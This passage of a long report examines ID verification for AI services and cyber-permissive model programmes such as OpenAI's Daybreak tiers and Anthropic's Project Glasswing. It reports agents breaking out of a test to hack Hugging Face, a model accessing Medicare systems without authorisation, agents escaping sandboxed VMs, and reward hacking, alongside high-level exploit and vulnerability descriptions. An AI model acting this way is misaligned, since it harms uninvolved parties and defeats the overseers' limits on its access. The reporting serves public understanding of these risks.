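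Persona later brought in the security firm Trail of Bits to test some of Song's claims. *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices* (Song, 2026) reports that Trail of Bits researchers spent three engineering weeks on the source code and found no evidence against those claims. They found no hidden access for law enforcement and no use of facial data in the sanctions check. They also confirmed that customers can have Persona keep data for at most three years. Song had earlier said that OpenAI's limit was one year. Anthropic says it sets its own limit, but its help page does not give the period.

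This is better evidence than a chief executive's word, but Persona chose the reviewer and the claims, and Trail of Bits did not see customer data. Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code.

In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the hackers got them through 5CA, a different vendor, and that the breach affected people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. A company can delete IDs quickly after routine checks and still have a store of them from disputes. Anthropic similarly needs to keep some images available to staff for appeals.

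Some users also object to Persona's investors. Peter Thiel co-founded both Founders Fund, a venture firm that has invested in Persona and Anthropic, and Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to American immigration authorities. Song denies any relationship with Palantir or those authorities. Founders Fund's investment does not give Palantir access to Persona's data, as vmfunc accepts, but it makes some people less willing to trust Persona's assurances.

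### People who cannot pass

Both companies exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Neither accepts a driving licence stored on a phone or a temporary paper card, even if the person is waiting for a permanent one. OpenAI accepts residence permits and American work-authorisation cards, which helps some migrants, but it only takes documents from countries it supports. Neither company's help page describes a way to prove identity without an accepted document. OpenAI suggests checking back later if verification is unavailable, and Anthropic offers its help form.

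People with the right documents can fail too. In the April 2025 forum thread, several OpenAI customers described getting stuck after a first attempt, in one case because a licence photo was blurry. The link to try again had expired, and OpenAI's site kept producing the same one. Persona told one customer to contact OpenAI, whose support team had not replied for days. At least one customer eventually got past the problem.

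In another post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer who signed as Mike L wrote that Persona had confirmed his ID in August 2025, but OpenAI still refused him access without giving a reason or letting him retry. Both decisions could be correct, since Persona checks the document and OpenAI decides who is eligible. But if OpenAI had made a mistake, he had no way to find out. OpenAI's current rule is not to explain its decisions, so customers it refuses now are in much the same position.

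These posts show how a check can fail but not how often it does, because people whose checks went smoothly have little reason to write about them. Neither company appears to have published a failure rate.

Sanctions screening also produces errors. Song told vmfunc that over 99% of the matches Persona finds against sanctions lists and lists of politicians are false, and that 20 entries on the sanctions lists cause more than 40% of all false matches. These figures cover all of Persona's customers, and he says OpenAI does not screen for politicians. The percentages are of matches, not of people screened, so most people are never falsely matched. Someone who shares a name and country with a sanctioned person may be falsely matched at every company that runs such a check.

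An OpenAI customer who fails an identity check keeps the older models and features, but a Claude user whom Anthropic has flagged may need to pass one to keep their account. An expired passport could therefore lead to that user losing the account.

### Missing evidence on misuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published evidence that ID checks reduced misuse. The earlier screening example used invented numbers, and the easiest of these for the companies to measure would be the share of legitimate users who fail the checks. They could also report what share of verified accounts they later banned, and compare it with the share for similar unverified accounts.

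Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI introduced its check at about the same time as new models, and the models themselves could have changed the amount of misuse. Attackers might also have moved to another company, which would improve OpenAI's numbers without reducing total harm. Forrester expects some ordinary users to leave too, for services that don't ask for ID or models they can run on their own computers.

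The companies have not published evidence about bulk copying either. A rival training its own model on another model's answers needs many of them, and may spread its requests over many accounts to stay below usage limits. Limiting each person to one account should make this more expensive. But a well-funded company could pay people to verify accounts on its behalf, and it is hard to say how much the rule slows it down.

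### Personhood credentials

Some of these aims can be met without knowing a person's name. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check once that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The person would then keep the credential on a device such as a phone.

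When the person signs up for a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the person holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else. The service also receives a pseudonym that stays the same each time the person returns, so it can limit each credential to one account and keep a banned user out. Another service would receive a different pseudonym, so the two could not combine their records to track the person. The issuer could not see where the person had used the credential.

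This would do much of what a passport check does to enforce one account per person, without the AI company holding passport images or face scans. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and someone with credentials from several issuers could open several accounts. An issuer that required a passport would also exclude the same people that OpenAI and Anthropic exclude now.

A personhood credential would help little with the most important decisions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could not check an anonymous user against a sanctions list, and Anthropic could not tell whether the user was an adult in a supported country unless the credential revealed more than personhood. Neither company could look up the user's employer, professional certificates or record of reporting software flaws, which both need to vet people for security work.

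## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets people for security work, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

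The programme began as a pilot in which OpenAI let people who proved their identity do security work with less interference from its safeguards. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI expected other developers to release similar models soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have its own models first. It also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

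On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, citing the principle of "democratized access". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first cyber-permissive model, trained to refuse less security work than the general version. Individuals joined by sending Persona a photo of a government ID, according to the software developer Willison (2026), who found the announcement "difficult to follow".

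By June the access programme was part of Daybreak, a larger effort that includes tools for finding and patching flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. Refusals were still a common complaint, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders also encountered them when using other developers' models. On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, and gave Red customers another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

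OpenAI's general models were also becoming more dangerous. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that a model at this level can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI had released in July.

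OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On 5 November, it gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers the same day and planned to give them all GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

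### The tiers in November 2026

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People and organisations doing authorised defensive work | People and organisations whose authorised work includes advanced flaw finding, exploit writing or simulated attacks |
| Typical tasks | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Penetration testing, proving that a flaw is exploitable, combining several flaws in one attack |
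| What changes | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol run without the outer cyber blocks | Customers also get models trained to refuse less |
| Newest specialised model | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber for all customers, GPT-6 Cyber for some |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the same checks for both tiers. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, limits them to approved uses, monitors them and asks them for legal statements about their work. Individuals also need the hardware security keys described earlier. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

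From the start, OpenAI has banned even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. With GPT-6 Cyber, it added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, protection against stolen logins, and checks that block some high-risk requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

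A company can also benefit from Daybreak without joining it. Security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture can use the models in products and services for their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access does not pass from the approved partner to its customers. IAPS proposed a similar arrangement for organisations such as the rural hospital.

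### Fewer blocks or a retrained model

The tiers differ in which of OpenAI's safeguards they loosen. Blue turns off the blocks imposed by classifiers that run separately from the model. Red loosens the model's trained refusals. These are part of its parameters, so OpenAI has to train a new version to change them, and Red customers get that version.

The outer blocks can stop routine defensive work. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. A defender might use this to check that a patch works. The default service flagged the request as a possible cyber risk and suggested joining Trusted Access for Cyber.

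For more aggressive requests, turning off the outer blocks makes almost no difference. OpenAI tested its models on requests such as bypassing logins and combining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI wrote this test itself and chose requests from the most sensitive end of security work, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for reviewing code, but it does suggest that a penetration tester who needs exploits gains very little from Blue.

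One published example is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies can keep someone logged in to a website, so criminals steal them to take over accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The program would work as well for a thief as for a tester, so here OpenAI relies almost entirely on approving the right people and monitoring what they do.

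GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive than GPT-5.6 Sol but not more skilful at every task, and OpenAI's own results were mixed. Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model's shorter reports. Sol also did better on a hard exploit-writing test under the standard limit of 300 turns per agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* nevertheless reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task.

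GPT-6 Cyber has a clearer advantage in skill, though the models still differ much more in what they are allowed to do. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. On a test of attacks over a network, it completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

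### Why OpenAI wants to keep records

When a model refuses very little, OpenAI relies more on reviewing past requests to catch misuse, which it cannot do under zero data retention. Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported in April that some applicants for the highest level had to give up zero data retention for this reason, and OpenAI's later terms exclude it from trusted access. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, notes that customers can still refuse to let OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak use. But OpenAI still holds a copy of their data, so a bank, for example, has to trust OpenAI's security as well as its model.

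### What GPT-6 Cyber found

The best evidence of GPT-6 Cyber's ability comes from Firefox, because its maker, Mozilla, checked the findings. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, some based on patches the model proposed. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said developers had already used several generations of AI models to strengthen the browser, so these flaws had survived earlier searches. His praise appeared in coverage of OpenAI's launch, but Mozilla had little reason to exaggerate the number of serious flaws in its own product.

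The Linux results are larger and harder to judge. In mid-October, OpenAI ran a group of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, on the latest Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the internet. News reports differ on what the figure of 948 counts. *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, by Fernholz for TechCrunch, says the model found 948 "potential issues", which understates the result. OpenAI's research post, quoted at length in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), shows that 948 is the number of distinct flaws for which the agents built a working exploit.

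| Stage of the Linux work | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws that the agents reported | 2,308 |
| Flaws that they could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Exploits that gave an ordinary user full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Flaws among the 948 that were previously unknown | 588 |

The agents first set aside about 93% of the code because ordinary users could not reach it or it mattered little for security. They searched the rest in 12 hours and spent another 30 hours trying to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated machine. They then wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, with the standard protections of a desktop Linux system switched on. All 948 flaws let someone who already has an ordinary account take full control of the computer, so an attacker would first need to gain access to such an account by other means.

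The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's API prices, or about $1,280 per flaw, not counting the staff who reviewed the results. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one such exploit, so OpenAI put the hypothetical value of the whole collection at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, though no contest would buy all 948 at those prices. In a smaller trial that gives a better idea of the economics, OpenAI spent $32,936 attacking an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened Linux system for which Google pays rewards, and got 21 exploits that it thinks could have earned about $1.5 million. A criminal group with an equivalent model would have the same low costs.

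OpenAI's own security researchers did most of the checking, and they review every exploit, patch and severity rating before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check for that mistake. It also consulted outside experts on ten of the agents' techniques, none of which the experts had seen before. This supports the claim that the techniques are new, but the experts did not verify all 948 exploits. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* takes the results seriously but says the report reads like marketing for the new model.

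The maintainers' decisions to accept or reject the patches will provide a stronger check. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws and prepared patches for another 43, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more. More than half of the 948 flaws were in none of these groups. The Vanguard USA is therefore wrong about Linux when it repeats CyberScoop's claim that the owners had patched everything.

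An earlier project shows a similar gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, had identified 858 issues in 41 open-source projects by August. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 263 finished patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. OpenAI now also offers tools for fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* describes Defense Factory, whose agents investigate reported flaws and propose fixes. Engineers still have to review and test each patch before using it.

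### Verified users and uncontrolled agents

Checking who starts a task does not control what an agent does during it. Suppose the penetration tester tells an agent to get into the bank's payment server, and the agent takes the easiest route, which goes through a supplier's network. The tester is honest and has the bank's permission, but the supplier never agreed to have its network broken into.

OpenAI had a similar incident in July 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, with their refusals of cyber requests reduced. The agents found flaws that let them reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates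 AI models, investigated the incident, which did not involve GPT-5.6-Cyber, and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

No identity check could have prevented this, because OpenAI was the user and had authorised the test. Reducing refusals had also removed one barrier that might have stopped an agent from attacking an outside company. Cyber-permissive models therefore need especially strong limits on which systems their agents can reach.

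An agent can also cause trouble without being given a security task. In June, during training, OpenAI asked an experimental model about public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model did not reach any patient records. OpenAI apologised in September.

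OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and again in late September after finding more incidents. The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI resumed in October with stronger protections and with its models cut off from the internet. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI worked to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a weakness in the test rather than doing the task.

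OpenAI then tested whether the model would attack a tempting service outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Cyber avoided doing so in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in every run with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber avoided it in 94.49% of runs without instructions. At those rates, 10,000 runs without instructions would produce about 7 violations by GPT-6 Cyber and about 550 by GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber may have been trained on something very similar to the test, so it could do worse in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI also worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

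The company has therefore added monitoring during the work itself. Its systems look for signs that an agent has left its authorised scope, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk requests. Customers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can turn on an automatic review that examines an agent's riskier actions before they run and can block destructive ones. OpenAI strongly encourages this but did not make it compulsory in August. It also tells customers to keep agents away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and to test the barriers regularly. Regular testing is important because, in OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines. OpenAI used the results to patch its systems.

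### Complaints about the Blue tier

Some researchers think OpenAI still restricts defenders too much. Max Justicz, co-founder of a robotics start-up, told Fernholz that OpenAI had recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. He had used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to find, in two hours, a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Other security professionals told TechCrunch that limits like these leave them at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

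Justicz's experience also helps explain why OpenAI might limit Blue. He is a hobbyist who says he joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, so some applicants seem to have to prove very little. If a criminal could join the same way, OpenAI would have good reason to keep the strongest functions for Red. I don't know of any published comparison of Blue before and after the change he describes, so it is hard to say how much defenders lost.

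Hugging Face's experience in July supports the complaint more strongly. When its staff tried to analyse the break-in, commercial models blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. This also kept the stolen login details in the log inside the company. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue closes this gap. It should do so for companies that have already joined, but a company that first applies during an attack may lose time. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready to run themselves.

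OpenAI responded by promising more access, telling TechCrunch that it aims to "dramatically expand Daybreak" to organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. One of its researchers said the company was devoting significant computing power to fixing open-source software for free. These commitments could help many defenders, but they do not address whether OpenAI made Blue less capable.

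### The $1 billion commitment

Even with permission to use the models, many defenders can't afford them or lack the staff to use them. Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploits, a significant expense for a small water utility. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. It is starting in the United States and giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. It wants them to use all the money within six months.

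Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI sets their prices, so the commitment probably costs it much less than $1 billion. A utility also can't use the credit to replace an old control system or hire an engineer. The commitment is still far more than the $1 million OpenAI offered after recent attacks on American water systems. In that smaller effort, teams used the models to review code and settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running.

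The money would pay for more than 800 searches the size of the Linux one if OpenAI gave it all out as credit. Few utilities could use that much credit. Most run software that other companies wrote, and somebody has to decide which findings matter and install the fixes without interrupting the service. The training and technical support may therefore be worth more to them than the credit, but OpenAI has not said how it will divide the money.

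OpenAI is piloting this kind of support with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps defend thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with guided training and practical help ranking and fixing flaws. This partly addresses the criticism from Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt that access programmes do too little for operators who can't easily patch. A rural public hospital could eventually benefit, but the pilot starts with public-sector and water-system defenders, and OpenAI has not said how many it will include.

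## Project Glasswing: giving a model to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, a week before OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of people, Anthropic announced a far more selective programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their software's flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

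Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source security. The credits pay only for Anthropic's own products, and OpenAI's later $1 billion likewise pays only for OpenAI's.

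Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It wanted the owners of the most important software to use that time to search their code.

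On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a Mythos-class model and potentially causing severe harm. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to release Mythos-class models more widely once the safeguards worked.

The company worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and then combine several blocks into a complete attack, and this ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

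Anthropic expects any advantage such models give attackers to be temporary. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Some people feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, and attackers did use them, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect the same of these models, after a dangerous transition in which attackers could gain more if developers release their models carelessly.

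### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic's researchers ran two tests that compare Mythos Preview directly with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model on general release at the time.

The first test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Mozilla had fixed them in the next version, and the researchers asked each model to write working exploits for the old one. The second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the software. The researchers graded the worst crash the model could cause from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

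| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source crashes at level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but the gap in exploits was far larger. This fits Anthropic's explanation of what worried it. The researchers attacked a replica of part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack, so the 181 exploits are not 181 ways to take over someone's computer.

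A model may also succeed on known flaws because it read about them in training. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published instructions for exploiting them. The researchers therefore mainly looked for flaws that nobody had reported.

For each program, they put the code on an isolated machine and asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with an instruction that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

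The researchers say this method found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Two other results are more relevant to the risk of a general release. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The model could also write an exploit without help from the public description of a flaw and the code that fixed it. One complicated Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. If many criminals could do this, a hospital that needs a week to install a patch could be attacked before the patch was in place.

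The results above all come from Anthropic, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on practice hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish. AISI called the model a step up at a time when models were already improving rapidly. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself.

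### Who got access

Anthropic chose the launch partners because so many other organisations depend on their software. Most of these partners would count as keystone defenders under the IAPS proposal.

The partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual computers and run penetration tests. Anthropic also allowed them to scan open-source software. Some found other uses. At one partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

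The announcement made organisations outside the group nervous. The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair at the time, called an urgent meeting with the heads of banks. Financial institutions then pressed Anthropic for access.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, which would bring the total to roughly 200. The new group spanned more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water, healthcare and communications services. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It required each partner to meet its security standards before getting access. The announcement doesn't name the new partners,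 but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

A rural hospital could benefit from Project Glasswing only indirectly, through a partner that makes its software. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

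Partners also learned things that outsiders needed to know. For example, a bank in the programme that found a flaw in a widely used networking product should tell the product's maker, but it may also want to warn a regulator or another bank. In May the American congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should prevent such warnings, as Quartz (2026) reported, and urged OpenAI and other developers to take the same approach. By then Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla had spoken publicly about flaws that Mythos had found in their products.

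### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

One of the first flaws Anthropic described in full was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. It often runs firewalls and other equipment connected directly to the internet.

When two computers exchange data, they number the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and bytes 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, in this case bytes 11 to 14, so it can resend only what is missing.

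Mythos Preview found that OpenBSD checked whether the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start, which was usually harmless. The model then found a second mistake. If one acknowledgement removed the only gap on the list and also created a new one, the program tried to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed.

This required the start of the range to be both below the existing gap and above everything the receiver had acknowledged so far, which should have been impossible. But the byte numbers start again from zero after reaching their maximum, and OpenBSD's method of comparing them gives wrong answers when two numbers are about two billion apart. Because OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, an attacker could choose a number that far away and satisfy both conditions at once. Anyone who could connect to the machine could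 therefore crash it repeatedly.

The search of OpenBSD that found this flaw took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading by itself because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure and has professional security reviewers confirm the most serious flaws before it reports them. It publishes the details after a fix is available, or no later than 135 days after its report. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed this flaw by 7 April, so Anthropic could explain it that day.

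A flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The announcement of Glasswing also featured a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The find was impressive, but according to the technical post, the flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to exploit.

### How many flaws the partners found

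By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

According to the most recent totals, released on 6 October, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software found about 5,500 more between April and October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were rated high or critical.

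The partners' figure comes from a survey that most of them didn't answer or weren't part of. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 organisations supplied data and that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. Because most partners are missing from the data, Anthropic calls the total an undercount and expects the true figure to be at least five times higher.

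The 33 partners in the survey found 129,000 flaws, and five times that is 645,000. They make up about a sixth of the 200 partners, so Anthropic's estimate is a little lower than it would be if every partner had found as many flaws as they did. But the 33 may not be typical. They found about 3,900 flaws each on average, and a company with a lot of code and a big security team can find many more than a small charity that maintains one program. Organisations that joined in June also had less than two months to search before the survey period ended. The total of 129,000 is almost certainly an undercount, but I wouldn't put much weight on the multiple of five.

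It is also unclear who verified the 129,000 flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes them as flaws in the partners' own systems, so the partners presumably checked them. They know their own code best and have little reason to exaggerate its flaws. But different companies may count and rate flaws differently, and an outsider can't check the total.

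Anthropic has disclosed more about its search of open-source software, in which six independent security firms check most of the findings. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real, but that only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical.

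The model is therefore much better at recognising a real flaw than at judging how serious it is. This was less obvious in April, when Anthropic reported that reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The later sample is almost nine times as large and includes only flaws the model rated as serious, so it gives a better idea of how many of those flaws will turn out to be less serious.

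Even the reviewed figures can change. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, and on 2 November it lowered its count of flaws reported to maintainers because many had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

Other data suggest that discoveries of serious flaws in software did rise sharply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws and found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity entries as any month before the Mythos announcement. The catalogue includes flaws found with OpenAI's models or with no AI at all, so Glasswing can't account for the whole increase. Mosk's comparison with Chinese companies, discussed earlier, makes it more likely that access to Mythos caused a good part of it.

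### Was Anthropic right to withhold it?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". He accepts that the partners are finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its data without releasing the details.

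His point about other models is partly right, and Anthropic concedes some of it. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked, including in the Linux kernel. They advise companies without access to Mythos to start searching with available models, which could probably find many hundreds of flaws. If the only danger had been that attackers would find flaws, withholding Mythos would have protected people much less than the announcement implied.

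Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write an exploit without help, while Mythos Preview did so regularly. Mozilla's results and the AISI tests are also strong evidence that Mythos was better than earlier models. An older or smaller model might still recognise many of the same flaws, particularly if someone shows it the faulty piece of code, but that is much easier than finding them by searching a whole program. A fair comparison would give both models the same program and budget, without hints, and count false alarms as well as real flaws.

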